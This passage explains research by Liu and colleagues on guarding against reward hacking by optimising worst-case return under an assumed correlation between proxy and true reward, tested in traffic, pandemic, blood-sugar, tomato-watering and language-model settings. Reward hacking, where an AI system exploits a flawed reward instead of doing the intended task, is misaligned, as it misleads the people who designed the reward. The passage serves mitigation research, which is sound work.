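The choice of policy depends heavily on r, the correlation that the designer has to assume. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one that led to the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for a traffic simulation and 0.9 for controlling a patient's blood sugar. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r. If the designer sets it too high, the guarantee doesn't hold.

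They compared their method with an earlier one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which also penalises departures from the reference policy. The tests covered traffic, pandemic restrictions, blood sugar, watering tomatoes and training a language model. The new method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. Because the method optimises worst-case returns, the improvement there is unsurprising, and the true reward is the more informative test.

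Another version assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This narrows the set of possible rewards and shows the designer which weights would hurt the policy most. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from training, such as the political cost of lockdowns, while the general version lost little. A designer who suspects a missing feature therefore has reason to prefer the general version, even though its worst cases are harder to interpret.

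The correlation doesn't limit errors in the reward for actions the reference policy never takes. In theory, the worst-case reward for those actions is therefore infinitely bad, so the new policy should avoid them. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unusual each action is, and it makes mistakes. Training this network for longer made policies take unfamiliar actions less often. Some policies still took them, so Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.
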